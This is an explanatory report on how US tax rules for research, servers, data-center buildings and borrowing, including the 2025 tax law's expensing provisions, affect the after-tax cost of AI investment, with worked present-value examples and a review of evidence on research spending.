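# How tax rules for research and computing hardware affect AI investment and safety spending

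## How does corporate income tax treat spending on research and computers?

Corporate income tax is a tax on a company's profits, meaning its receipts minus the costs that the law lets it deduct. In the United States the federal rate is 21%, and the tax raises roughly $450–500 billion a year, about 8 to 10% of federal tax receipts, according to EconoFact's *Taxing Domestic and Multinational Corporations* (2026). The deduction rules differ for researchers' salaries, servers and buildings. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily on all three, so these rules affect the after-tax cost of training their systems, running them and testing whether they are safe.

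### Deductions and credits

Taxable income is a corporation's receipts minus its allowable deductions, which include wages, interest, advertising and the cost of goods sold, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. If a profitable company spends $100 and can deduct all of it, its taxable income falls by $100 and its tax bill by $21, so the purchase costs it $79 after tax.

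A tax credit directly reduces the tax a company owes, so a dollar of credit saves a dollar, while a dollar of deduction saves 21 cents. Credits usually cover only a share of a cost. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on July 4, 2025 (the "2025 tax law"), raised the credit for building semiconductor factories in the United States from 25% to 35% of the investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). A chip maker that spends $100 on a qualifying factory therefore owes $35 less in tax.

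A company can deduct the cost of its research, and it may also claim the research credit, a federal tax credit for a share of qualifying research costs above a base amount. If it claims the credit, it must reduce its deduction by the same amount. With a $10 credit on $100 of research, it deducts $90 and saves $28.90 in tax, rather than the $31 it would save if it could deduct the full $100.

Deductions for research and computers don't help much in a year without profit. Taxable income cannot fall below zero, so a company whose deductions exceed its receipts has to carry the loss forward and deduct it from later profits.

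### At once, over a legal life, or never

The timing of a company's tax deduction depends first on how long the purchase will last. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022) separates current expenses, such as labor and materials used up within a year, from capital expenses, such as patents and computer systems. A company deducts current expenses in the year it incurs them, and normally spreads the deduction for capital expenses over a period set by the tax code.

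Expensing means deducting the whole cost of an investment or research project in the first year. Spreading the deduction over multiple years is called depreciation for equipment and buildings, and amortization for research and other intangible costs. Land gets no yearly deduction because it does not wear out, become obsolete or get used up, according to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Publication 946 (2024), How To Depreciate Property* (2024). A company subtracts the price of land only when it sells the land and calculates its gain.

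The same $100 of spending eventually saves a company $21 in tax under each treatment, and only the timing differs. If the company expenses the $100, it saves the full $21 this year. If it deducts $20 a year for five years, it saves $4.20 a year. If it deducts the $100 over 39 years, the standard life for a commercial building, it saves about 54 cents a year.

Present value puts a price on the waiting. At 5% interest, 95 cents today grows to a dollar in a year, so a dollar due in a year is worth about 95 cents now. In general, a dollar due in *t* years at interest rate *r* is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. Applied to the $100 purchase, with the first part of the deduction taken immediately, that gives:

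| How the company deducts $100 | Total tax saved | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| In 5 equal yearly parts | $21.00 | $19.09 |
| In 15 equal yearly parts | $21.00 | $15.26 |
| In 39 equal yearly parts | $21.00 | $9.62 |
| Never (land, while the company keeps it) | $0 | $0 |

Expensing instead of using a five-year schedule is thus worth $1.91 per $100 at 5% interest and $3.49 at 10%. The gain is far larger for long-lived property.

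Thomas Brosy of the Tax Policy Center points out in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* that much of the budget cost of expensing comes from moving future deductions into the present, so the Treasury collects less now and more later.

### Which rule applies to what an AI developer buys

For spending inside the United States in 2026, the federal rules are:

- Staff: the company deducts wages at once, whether or not the work is research.
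- Rented compute: the company deducts the fees at once, as it would any rent.
- Owned servers: these are depreciable equipment, but the company can deduct the full cost in the first year.
- Buildings: the company depreciates them over 39 years and deducts nothing for the land underneath.
- Power: the company deducts its electricity bills at once, as a running cost.

The first-year write-off for servers comes from bonus depreciation, a rule that lets a company immediately deduct a share of the cost of qualifying equipment. The IRS sets that share at 100% for property that a company acquired and put into service after January 19, 2025. A later section shows the value of this deduction for a whole data center.

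A company that does research abroad has to amortize the cost over 15 years, including researchers' pay and the laboratory's rent and utilities. It can deduct the cost of domestic research immediately. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) notes that this deduction includes the cost of developing software. Software development is a good part of what AI engineers do.

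The research deduction excludes the purchase of depreciable property but counts the yearly depreciation on that property as a research cost, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §174A*. A company therefore can't deduct the purchase price of a server as a research expense, even if researchers train models on it. The one new break for buildings in the 2025 tax law is a temporary write-off for those in which a company manufactures, produces or refines tangible goods. A chip factory fits that description, but a data center ordinarily doesn't because it sells computation.

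The write-off generally goes to the owner of the equipment, not to someone who leases it. When an AI developer rents its computing from a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and data-center companies, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta), the hyperscaler takes the first-year deduction on the servers and the developer deducts only the fees it pays. The developer benefits from the hyperscaler's deduction only if it leads the hyperscaler to charge less.

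### Why taxable profit differs from reported profit

A large company calculates its profit twice. It reports book income to shareholders under accounting standards meant to show how the business is doing, and taxable income to the IRS under rules Congress wrote partly to encourage certain kinds of spending. Spending on computers now creates a large difference between the two.

In its accounts, Microsoft spreads the cost of servers and network equipment evenly over two to six years. Fortune (2026) reports that hyperscalers generally use about five or six years for AI hardware, and also includes the view that the hardware's real economic life is much shorter. The estimated life affects only the accounts. Say a company buys a $100 server, spreads the cost over five years in its accounts, and deducts the full cost for tax in the first year. That year, the accounts show a cost of $20 and the tax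 return shows $100, so taxable profit is $80 below reported profit. In each of the next four years, the accounts show another $20 and the tax return shows nothing, so after five years both total $100.

The Congressional Research Service's *A Look at Book-Tax Differences for Large Corporations* (2021) classifies depreciation as a temporary difference for this reason, and identifies bonus and accelerated depreciation as a major factor in the overall book-tax gap. Companies record the postponed tax as a deferred tax liability. Microsoft's deferred tax liability for depreciation rose from $5.7 billion to $17.7 billion in the year to June 2026.

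In *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate*, Matthew Gardner (2026) calculated that Microsoft owed $2.46 billion in current federal tax on $101 billion of US profit that same year, $18.7 billion less than it would have owed at the 21% rate. Gardner, who writes for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy and is sharply critical of the 2025 tax law, attributes two-thirds of the shortfall, or about $12.5 billion, to accelerated depreciation. That is close to the $12 billion rise in the deferred liability, so most of the tax that Gardner describes as avoided is recorded in Microsoft's own accounts as postponed. The postponement can last a long time, however, because a company that increases its hardware purchases every year adds new write-offs faster than the old ones run out.

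Research spending has had the opposite effect. Companies generally record research as an expense when they spend the money, and Microsoft includes AI training costs in its research expense. But between 2022 and 2024, tax law required companies to spread deductions for domestic research over five years, which made their taxable profit higher than it would otherwise have been. In June 2026, Microsoft still had a deferred tax asset of $15.3 billion for research costs it had yet to deduct.

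Congress tried to limit the gap with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which imposed a 15% minimum tax on the book income of companies that average more than $1 billion in such income. But the minimum tax also allows accelerated depreciation, which is one reason critics expect it to raise little.

### From 1954 to 2025

Before 1954 the tax code had no specific rule for research. In *Demystifying Sections 174 and 174A After the OBBBA*, tax lawyers Levy and Christenson (2025) quote that year's House report on how the general rules applied. A company could amortize the cost of research that led to a patent over the patent's known life, and it could write off a project it abandoned. But it could not amortize the cost of a successful project with no definite lifespan. In 1954 Congress fixed this by letting companies deduct research costs either immediately or over at least five years.

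Congress enacted the research credit in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it 16 times, and made it permanent in 2015. Bonus depreciation also began as a temporary measure. Congress introduced it in 2002 as a 30% first-year write-off, meant to stimulate the economy after the 2001 recession.

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%, which reduced the tax saved by a $100 deduction from $35 to $21. It raised bonus depreciation to 100% through 2022, with the share then falling by 20 points a year. Starting in 2022, it also required businesses to deduct research spending over five years for domestic work and 15 years for foreign work, instead of immediately. The legislative history cites the ordinary principle that a business should spread the cost of an asset that lasts more than a year. Many taxpayers expected Congress to reverse the research rule before it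 took effect, but Congress did not. From 2023, businesses wrote off both research and equipment more slowly than they had a few years earlier.

The 2025 tax law restored full expensing for equipment and domestic research, this time without an expiry date. Foreign research costs must still be deducted over 15 years. Companies that have not fully deducted their research costs from 2022–2024 may deduct the remainder over one or two years. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimates that, over ten years, bonus depreciation will cost $363 billion and research expensing $141 billion, according to Brosy.

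### Neutrality and spillovers

People defend these provisions with two easily confused arguments, one about investment of any kind and the other about research alone.

The argument for neutral expensing is that a tax on profit should not stop a company from making an investment that would be worthwhile without the tax. Suppose a machine costs $100, brings in $110 a year later, and is then worthless. Without the tax, it earns 10%. If the company can deduct the $100 only when the income arrives, it pays 21% of the $10 profit, or $2.10, and keeps $107.90. The return falls to 7.9%, so an investor who needs 10% will not buy the machine.

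If the company can instead expense the machine, it saves $21 immediately and has only $79 of its own money invested. A year later it pays 21% of the full $110, or $23.10, and keeps $86.90. That is a 10% return on $79, the same as with no tax. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Tax Credit* (2016) likewise describes expensing as taxing the return on research at a marginal effective rate of zero. The government still receives $23.10 after giving up $21, and it would receive more from a more profitable machine.

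The Tax Foundation (2024), a think tank that favors this approach, says, "Any policy short of full expensing discourages capital investment." In the same presentation, it criticizes the shift in tax breaks from general deductions toward subsidies for particular kinds of investment. These positions are consistent, because neutrality is a reason to expense servers, laboratories and office blocks alike, but not to give any of them a special credit.

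US law is only partly neutral by this standard. Most buildings are still depreciated over 39 years, which encourages companies to spend on equipment instead. Interest is also deductible, within limits, so a company that borrows to buy equipment it can expense may have an effective tax rate below zero.

The spillover argument is that a company that does research cannot keep all of the benefit. Rivals take its products apart to see how they work, its scientists change jobs, and customers often pay less for a new product than it is worth to them. The Congressional Research Service's 2022 report cites numerous studies in which the average return to society was two to four times the return to the company. If that is right, companies will do too little research even when tax does not discourage it, and the remedy is a subsidy that goes beyond expensing. US law has long provided one. The Treasury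 estimated that under the rules of 2016, expensing and the research credit together made the user cost of capital (roughly, the pre-tax return an investment must earn to pay for itself) 15% to 26% lower for research than for equipment.

Spillovers give a much weaker reason to subsidize servers themselves, since a server's owner can charge for most of what it does. Spillovers also justify a subsidy only if they benefit others. The Belfer Center's 2021 policy brief *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* objects that the credit covers research into better-targeted advertising and into promoting controversial social media posts, where the harm to everyone else may outweigh the growth. The estimate of two to four times is an average over many kinds of past research, so we can't use it to determine whether a given AI project will leave outsiders better or worse off. People disagree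 about whether the spillovers from some AI projects are good or bad.

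## How much does an immediate write-off cut the cost of a data center?

With bonus depreciation, a company deducts the price of a server at once instead of over six tax years, and can use the postponed tax money in the meantime. At an 8% discount rate, that is worth about 2.6% of the server's price. For a whole data center, the gain is slightly smaller as a share of the cost because the building doesn't qualify.

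### What qualifies, and what happens without the rule

Bonus depreciation covers software, equipment with a tax life of 20 years or less, and many interior improvements to existing buildings. Computers, AI chips, and specialized electrical and cooling systems can qualify, according to *Data Center Dangers Strategic Depreciation and Tax Planning*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO.

The date a company signed a binding purchase contract determines whether equipment meets the January 2025 cutoff for the 100% deduction. If a company signed such a contract for servers in 2024 and began using them in 2026, it can deduct only 20% of their cost immediately, the share the 2017 law set for 2026. A company also can't take the deduction until the equipment is ready for use, so it can't yet deduct chips it has paid for but is storing until its data center gets power.

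Servers and chips have a five-year tax life. Under the ordinary schedule, a company at first deducts 40% of the remaining balance each year, twice the rate of equal annual deductions. The law treats the equipment as if it arrived halfway through the first year, so the write-off spans six tax years and the first deduction is half of 40%, or 20% of the price. The second is 40% of the remaining 80%, or 32%, and the third is 40% of the remaining 48%, or 19.2%. The company then spreads the last 28.8% evenly over two and a half years, which gives deductions of 11.52%, 11.52% and 5.76%.

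### A $10 billion server purchase

Suppose a company with plenty of taxable profit buys $10 billion of servers. The table shows how much federal tax it saves each year at the 21% rate.

| Tax year | Ordinary schedule | Expensing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420 million | $2,100 million | +$1,680 million |
| 2 | $672 million | $0 | −$672 million |
| 3 | $403 million | $0 | −$403 million |
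| 4 | $242 million | $0 | −$242 million |
| 5 | $242 million | $0 | −$242 million |
| 6 | $121 million | $0 | −$121 million |
| Total | $2,100 million | $2,100 million | $0 |

Expensing cuts the first year's tax by an extra $1.68 billion, all of which the company pays back without interest through higher taxes over the next five years.

To value the loan, let *z* be the present value of the deductions for each dollar of the price. With expensing, *z* is 1. Under the ordinary schedule, with the first deduction taken immediately and an 8% discount rate:

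*z* = 0.20 + 0.32/1.08 + 0.192/1.08² + 0.1152/1.08³ + 0.1152/1.08⁴ + 0.0576/1.08⁵ ≈ 0.876

Expensing lets a company deduct the full price of its servers immediately, while deductions spread over the depreciation schedule have a present value of only 87.6% of the price. At a 21% tax rate, the gain from expensing is 0.21 × (1 − 0.876), or 2.6% of the price. On $10 billion of servers, that is $260 million.

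Economists put the same quantities into a formula for how tax changes the cost of capital:

(1 − *tz* − *k*)/(1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the tax rate and *k* is any tax credit per dollar of equipment. The top of the fraction is what a dollar of equipment costs after tax savings, and the bottom is the share of each dollar of income that the company keeps. The result is the present value of the income that a dollar of equipment must bring in to pay for itself. For servers, the result is 1.033 under the ordinary schedule and exactly 1 with expensing. Expensing therefore cuts the income the company needs from its servers from $10.33 billion to $10 billion, or by 3.2%.

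Expensing could lower the price of rented computing by at most roughly 3.2%, even if the owner passed on the entire gain. The actual effect would be smaller, since the price also has to cover electricity, staff and the building.

The value of expensing depends on the tax rate. At the 35% corporate rate that applied until 2017, the same write-off would have been worth 4.3% of the price. The value also depends on how quickly companies could otherwise have deducted the price. Without the 2025 tax law, they could still have expensed 20% of the price of equipment in 2026, so the law added about 2.1% that year. The full 2.6% applies from 2027, when that 20% allowance would have ended.

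### Is it a 20% discount?

Pomerleau (2026) notes in *Does the Federal Tax Code Single Out AI for Special Treatment?* that some lawmakers and commentators have suggested that the federal government is subsidizing data centers. A company that buys $10 billion of servers and expenses them cuts its tax bill by $2.1 billion. It would save the same amount in total under the ordinary depreciation schedule, and it saves the same amount when it spends $10 billion on salaries, so the write-off itself does not take about 20% off the price of a server.

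A more careful version would count only the extra $1.68 billion saved in the first year, which is 16.8% of the price. This is right only if the company places no value on money it will receive a year or more from now, so the gain from expensing servers can't exceed 16.8% at any discount rate.

An example on the Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site, shows how first-year figures mislead. In it, half the cost of a $10 million data center qualifies for expensing, and the blog puts the first-year tax saving at about $1.75 million. That figure assumes a 35% tax rate and ignores the later deductions the owner gives up. With a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, the gain after accounting for those deductions is about $0.7 million, even if they would have been spread over 39 years.

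Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* says that lower tax bills can speed up investment returns "exponentially." The effect is much more modest in the Tax Foundation's model of a hypothetical $1 billion data center. The annual return rises from 9.77% under the rules that would have applied in 2027 without the 2025 tax law to 10.56% under the new ones.

That increase of 0.79 points could still decide whether a company that requires a 10% return builds the data center. But in the same model, the return falls by 0.14 points if higher operating costs cut the operating margin by half a point. At that rate, a drop of about 3% in what the data center can charge for computing would cancel the whole benefit of the new law. A later section covers whether companies actually build more because of the write-off.

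The word "discount" fits the research credit better than an immediate write-off, because a company does not pay back the credit through smaller deductions every year afterward. Heer (2026), in *How Meta Uses A.I. Data Centres to Avoid Billions in Federal Taxes*, quotes a New York Times report on the credit that Meta is claiming a "taxpayer-provided discount" on AI chips.

### Which discount rate?

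There is no single correct discount rate. A company that is sure to have taxable profit can count on its future deductions, so it has reason to discount them at close to its borrowing rate. A company short of cash may value money now much more highly and so use a higher rate. The rate should include inflation, because US law doesn't adjust depreciation deductions for rising prices.

The next table shows the value of expensing at three rates, as a share of the purchase price. The last column is hypothetical for data centers because their buildings don't qualify.

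| Discount rate | Servers (5-year life) | Other improvements (15-year life) | Buildings (39-year life) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 11.4% |
| 8% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 14.1% |
| 12% | 3.6% | 10.1% | 16.0% |

The Tax Foundation gets a similar result for a $1,000 computer system. It calculates that spreading the write-off over five equal deductions costs the company $25.74, or 2.6% of the price, at a 7% discount rate.

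An immediate write-off cuts the cost of servers by a few percent under any ordinary assumption. The gain is small because the old schedule already let a company deduct more than half of the price by the second year. The gain is larger for long-lived property, but data centers get it on only a small part of their cost.

### The building, and the engineers who take it apart

The Tax Foundation's example of a $1 billion data center, which excludes land, consists of $650 million in five-year property (mostly servers and chips), $80 million in 15-year property and $270 million in 39-year property. At an 8% discount rate, an immediate write-off is worth about $17 million on the five-year property and $6 million on the 15-year property, which together equal 2.3% of the total cost.

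The company would gain another $38 million if Congress also let it expense the building, more than it now gains on all the initial equipment. In the Tax Foundation's model, this would raise the return from 10.56% to 11.24%. Data centers ordinarily don't qualify for the temporary write-off for structures, and the Tax Foundation treats them as ineligible in its analysis. A July 2026 op-ed in the Washington Examiner nevertheless credits that write-off with setting off a race to build data centers.

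Owners have a strong reason to classify as little as possible as "building," because a building is written off over 39 years and equipment can be written off in one. They commission a cost segregation study, in which engineers and tax specialists divide the construction cost into separate assets. For example, one electrical contract might cover both the ordinary lighting, which is part of the building, and the servers' dedicated power supply, which can count as equipment.

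BDO recommends starting the study before construction, so that the contractor can list the costs separately in the original contracts. The study can't be finished until the project is complete. In a renovation, electrical systems, flooring and cooling installed inside the existing building can count as 15-year improvements, which the owner can write off immediately, but elevators, extensions and exterior work don't count.

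The Compute Law Blog says that a cost segregation study can move 40% to 60% of an AI data center's construction cost into categories with shorter depreciation lives. It's a weak source, and the share will vary with the design and with whether "construction cost" includes the servers. The value of each dollar moved is easier to establish. If a study moves $100 million of wiring and cooling equipment from the 39-year category to the five-year one, and the owner deducts it all immediately, the gain is $14.1 million at an 8% discount rate. The owner would get $11.5 million of that from reclassification alone, under the ordinary five-year schedule. Bonus depreciation adds the other $2.6 million.

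### The credit OpenAI asked for

A tax credit for the same purchase would be worth far more than an immediate write-off. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to extend the tax credit for semiconductor factories to AI data centers, domestic AI server production, and grid equipment such as transformers. It argued that this would lower the cost of capital and speed up construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*. The article gives the credit's original rate of 25%; the current rate is 35%.

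If the 35% credit applied to the $10 billion of servers, the buyer would subtract $3.5 billion from its tax bill. A company that claims an investment credit normally has to reduce its deductions by the amount of the credit, which here would cost it $735 million. The net gain would be about $2.8 billion, more than ten times the $260 million from expensing. The result of the cost-of-capital formula would fall from 1 to 0.65.

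OpenAI's request was less specific than this example. A credit for producing servers would go to the manufacturer, and a credit for "data centers" might or might not include the computers inside. For the Tax Foundation's $1 billion project, a 35% credit would be worth $350 million if it covered everything and about $120 million if it left out the five-year property. Congress lets companies take the chip-factory credit as a cash payment, and the same option for data centers would help a developer that has no taxable profit to deduct from.

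Tom's Hardware says that such an extension would probably need legislation, because Congress defined what the credit covers.

### Why borrowing can make the tax rate negative

Under expensing, the effective tax rate is zero on investments that a company pays for with its own money, as the RealClearMarkets op-ed *The Unsung Hero of the OBBBA* (2025) correctly says. If the company borrows, the interest deduction pushes the rate below zero.

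Take the earlier example of the $100 machine that brings in $110 a year later, and suppose that the company borrows at 10%. Without any tax it would exactly break even, since it would owe the lender $110. A company that expenses the machine saves $21 in tax at once and needs to borrow only $79, so it owes the lender $86.90. Its profit depends on which deductions the law allows:

| When the company deducts the machine | Is interest deductible? | Profit after tax and repayment |
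|---|---|---|
| When the income arrives | No | −$2.10 |
| When the income arrives | Yes | $0 |
| At once | No | $0 |
| At once | Yes | +$1.66 |

Either tax break alone removes the tax on this investment. With both, the company makes $1.66 on a project that would earn nothing if there were no tax. Even a machine that brought in only $108 would make 8 cents, although it would lose $2 if there were no tax. In *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, Batchelder (2026) objects to expensing partly because it can turn a debt-financed investment that loses money before tax into one that makes money after tax.

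The Tax Foundation maintains that expensing removes a tax penalty without creating a subsidy. This is true when a company pays for an investment with its own money, and the Tax Foundation's model of the data center leaves out interest. The disagreement is about whether to blame expensing or the interest deduction for the subsidy that can result when a company uses both. *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law* (Gale, Looney and Patel, 2026) blames the combination. It proposes extending expensing and ending the deduction for interest, which would bring the effective rate to zero however a company financed its investment.

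In November 2026, Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* applied the argument to AI, contending that the tax code subsidizes corporate borrowing for data centers, which encourages companies to finance them with debt and increases financial risk. Brosy and his colleague Elena Patel also estimated an effective tax rate of −46% on investment in computer equipment, according to Pomerleau's *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)* (2026).

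A rate of −46% means that the subsidy equals 46% of the investment's return, not 46% of the price of a server, which is a much larger number. Suppose a company expenses its equipment and borrows the rest of the money at 6%, with inflation at 2%. The lender earns 4% after inflation. Because the company deducts its interest, the loan costs it only 4.74%, or 2.74% after inflation, so the equipment needs to earn only 2.74% to break even. The tax subsidy is the difference of 1.26 points, or $1.26 a year for each $100 invested. Dividing 1.26 by 2.74 gives 46%, so these assumptions are enough to produce a rate of −46%.

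Two things limit the subsidy, the first being the tax lenders pay on interest. If the lender in the one-year example paid 21% on its $7.90 of interest, the Treasury would get back the full $1.66. In practice, much interest goes to lenders who pay little or no US tax on it, such as pension funds. The Congressional Research Service cites the limited taxation of interest as one reason the system "heavily favors" debt.

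The other limit is a cap on interest deductions, which for most large companies is 30% of a measure of income. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to calculate that income after subtracting depreciation, so a large write-off could shrink the interest deduction. The 2025 tax law changed the measure back to income before depreciation. A company with $1 billion of income before depreciation and an $800 million equipment write-off could deduct at most $60 million of interest under the earlier rule, and can now deduct up to $300 million. BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know* suggests that this change may make future data-center owners more willing to borrow.

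Some AI projects do rely heavily on debt. Columbia Business School describes a data center linked to Meta with roughly $27 billion in debt, held through a chain of separate legal entities. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, was less worried than Brookings about the danger to the wider economy. In January 2026, it judged the risks to financial stability from the AI boom to be moderate, though it thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

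Neither the write-off nor the interest deduction is specific to AI, so a trucking company that borrows to buy trucks gets the same treatment. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, notes that Republicans did not design the 2025 investment breaks for the AI boom, but that hyperscalers use them heavily.

### How long do the chips last?

Some critics think AI chips lose their economic value well before the end of the five or six years over which hyperscalers depreciate them. The Tax Foundation assumes in its model that a data center replaces its servers and chips about every five years.

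The number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its servers makes a big difference to its reported profit. If it spreads $10 billion over six years, it records a cost of $1.67 billion a year, compared with $3.33 billion a year over three years. Its tax bill is the same in either case.

How generous the tax rules are depends on how long the chips actually last. A traditional income tax would let a company deduct equipment as it loses value. If chips lose value evenly over three years, those deductions have a present value of 0.93 per dollar at an 8% discount rate. Over six years, the present value is 0.83. The ordinary tax schedule's 0.876 corresponds to a life of four to five years. That schedule was therefore too slow for AI chips if the critics are right about short lives, and part of the benefit of expensing corrects for that. If the companies are right, the schedule was already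 favorable, and expensing increased the advantage.

Expensing a chip, rather than deducting its price as it loses value, is worth 1.5% of the price if the chip lasts three years and 3.5% if it lasts six. Batchelder makes a similar comparison for the whole economy and estimates that expensing costs around $2 trillion over ten years. The Joint Committee on Taxation's estimate for bonus depreciation is far lower, at $363 billion, partly because it measures the change from earlier law, which already let companies deduct equipment faster than it wore out.

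Expensing also saves less when a company scraps a server early, because the ordinary schedule would have let it deduct the rest of the cost in that year. For a server scrapped in the third tax year, expensing is worth 1.9% of the price instead of 2.6%. If the company sells an expensed server, it owes tax on the whole sale price because it has no remaining cost to subtract.

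## Does the tax treatment of research change how much research companies do?

In 2022, a company could immediately deduct the full price of a server but only 10% of the salary of the engineer who wrote software for it. The limit on salaries came from the research amortization rule in the 2017 tax law, which was in force for three years, long enough for economists to look for an effect on research budgets.

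### A tax bill without a profit

Companies deducted 10% of the cost of domestic research, including software development, in the first year, 20% in each of the next four, and the last 10% in the sixth. The first year counted as half a year, as with servers. Foreign research followed a 15-year schedule, with a first-year deduction of only 3.3%.

A company that spends all of its $100 million revenue on domestic research makes no profit and, with expensing, would owe no tax. Under the 2022 rule, it deducts $10 million in the first year, reports a taxable profit of $90 million and owes $18.9 million.

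If revenue and research stay at $100 million a year, the bill shrinks as deductions for earlier years accumulate:

| Year | Research deducted | Taxable profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $90 million | $18.9 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $70 million | $14.7 million |
| 3 | $50 million | $50 million | $10.5 million |
| 4 | $70 million | $30 million | $6.3 million |
| 5 | $90 million | $10 million | $2.1 million |
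| 6 | $100 million | $0 | $0 |

By then the company has paid $52.5 million in tax despite making no profit. It gets that money back only if it later cuts its research spending and has profits to deduct the leftover costs from. As long as a company's research spending keeps growing, its yearly deduction stays below what it spends. If the spending doubles every year, the deduction levels off at about 29% of that year's spending.

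The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, gives a smaller example of the same case. A company with $1 million of revenue and five engineers paid $200,000 each owes $189,000 in tax, nearly the pay of one engineer. The newsletter says the rule could also cover servers and hosting, which matters more to an AI developer than to most software companies. An AI lab with $4 billion of revenue and $6 billion of domestic research spending would lose $2 billion and still owe $714 million in tax, unless it could deduct losses from earlier years.

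Most of this tax is a loan to the government. At an 8% discount rate, the present value of the deductions for each dollar of research is:

*z* = 0.10 + 0.20/1.08 + 0.20/1.08² + 0.20/1.08³ + 0.20/1.08⁴ + 0.10/1.08⁵ ≈ 0.830

The lasting cost is 0.21 × (1 − 0.830), or about 3.6% of the spending. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, get the same result for a company that spends $304 million on research. The present value of its tax saving falls 17%, from $63.8 million to $53.0 million. *Bad breaks*, a policy brief by the same three economists published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says the rule cut the present value of research benefits "by half." A cut that large would require a discount rate of about 38%.

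The rule made $100 million of research about $3.6 million more expensive for a company that could borrow easily, which is a reason to do slightly less research. A company that could not borrow had to find $18.9 million in the first year, and a cash bill like that can force a company to cut a project it would rather keep.

### What Congress repaired in 2025

The 2025 tax law restored expensing for domestic research, but companies can still choose to amortize the cost over at least five years, which may suit a company with no profit to deduct from. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) calls research the most favored type of investment in the federal tax code, now that expensing is available again alongside the research credit.

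PwC notes that companies can also decline the law's catch-up deduction for research from 2022 to 2024 and keep to the old schedule. The company in the example would have had $210 million left to deduct, worth $44.1 million in tax, the same amount it had paid over those three years. But it would not have got that money back in 2025, because it had no taxable profit that year and the deduction would only have given it a loss to carry forward. A company with large profits could use the whole deduction at once.

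Smaller companies got better terms. According to Levy and Christenson, those with gross receipts under $31 million could apply expensing retroactively by amending their old returns, which could bring a cash refund. *Section 174*, by the accounting firm Burkland Associates, gives July 6, 2026 as the final deadline for amending, with earlier deadlines for some returns.

The catch-up deductions cannot have caused any of the research from 2022 to 2024, because companies had already done it. They can increase later research only by giving companies cash. They may also affect other tax calculations. PwC reads the IRS guidance as treating the catch-up as amortization, which would let some companies deduct more interest. Bloomberg Law warns in *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* (2026) that large research deductions can change a company's exposure to the minimum tax.

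At an 8% discount rate, the 15-year schedule that remains for foreign research costs a company about 8.5% of its research spending compared with expensing. A company that abandons a foreign project or sells the result must still spread the deductions over the full 15 years. The penalty may not apply in full when a foreign subsidiary does the research, because the host country's tax rules apply as usual and the US schedule affects only any US tax on the subsidiary's income.

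Ashraf and Cole object in *The Hidden Costs of Foreign R&D Amortization*, a Tax Foundation article, that foreign research usually adds to research at home. A US company may need it to adapt a product to another country's language or regulations, or may buy a foreign research team and then invest in the United States to build on its work. They also argue that a US company will bid less for a research-heavy foreign company than a foreign rival that can expense the same research costs. Their evidence is mostly about multinationals in general. An AI lab choosing where to put its next team of 50 researchers might well respond to an 8.5% penalty, although differences in pay between countries can be larger.

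### The first year of the rule

Cowx and colleagues used the fact that companies' financial years end in different months. The rule applied to tax years that began in 2022 or later, so a company that uses the calendar year came under it in January 2022, but one whose year ran from October 2021 to September 2022 could still expense its research during that year.

The economists used the accounts of 1,011 US public companies from 2019 to 2022, leaving out finance and utilities. All had reported research spending before the change. The financial years of 918 companies ended in December, leaving only 93 in the comparison group, whose years ended in September, October or November. The economists measured research as a share of each company's assets, and calculated how much more that share changed in the December group than in the comparison group. They also weighted the companies so that the two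 groups matched on traits such as size, age, debt and cash.

The rule clearly raised tax payments. Among profitable companies, cash taxes rose by 9.6 percentage points of pre-tax income, against an average rate of 20.2%. Research fell by 0.6% of assets, or 4.5% of its average level. The cuts were much larger in some groups:

| December companies | Fall in research relative to similar comparison companies |
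|---|---|
| All | 4.5% |
| Most research-intensive third | 11.6% |
| Operating only in the United States | 11.4% |
| Negative cash flow from operations | 14.0% |
| Most financially constrained, by an index of size and age | 26.1% |

This pattern suggests that a shortage of cash reduced research more than its higher cost did. In the cost-of-capital formula used earlier for servers, the rule raised the income that research must bring in by 4.5%. An increase that small seems unlikely, by itself, to make a company cut a quarter of its research. Companies with negative cash flow often owe no tax, which would weaken this explanation, but the economists still found cuts among constrained companies likely to have taxable income. However, constrained companies made significantly larger cuts than unconstrained ones on only three of the economists' five measures of financial constraint.

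*When Tax Shields Shrink* (Chen, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) found that companies affected by the 2017 law's limit on interest deductions went on to produce fewer and lower-quality patents than unaffected companies. The limit did not change the deduction for research, so this finding also suggests that the cash companies have available affects their research.

Companies with plenty of cash kept up their research in 2022 and cut other spending instead. Across the December group, share buybacks fell by about a third and capital spending by almost a fifth, and many of the companies with plenty of cash made similar cuts. Higher taxes on research may therefore lead a rich company to buy fewer machines before it lays off any researchers.

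The study has some serious weaknesses. When the economists kept only the December companies that had disclosed an effect from the rule, the estimated fall was the same size but no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). The fall is also harder to attribute to the rule because, in the quarterly data, it began in the first quarter of 2022, when many executives still expected Congress to repeal the rule. One manager at Brewer Science, a materials company, said, "we really didn't plan for it."

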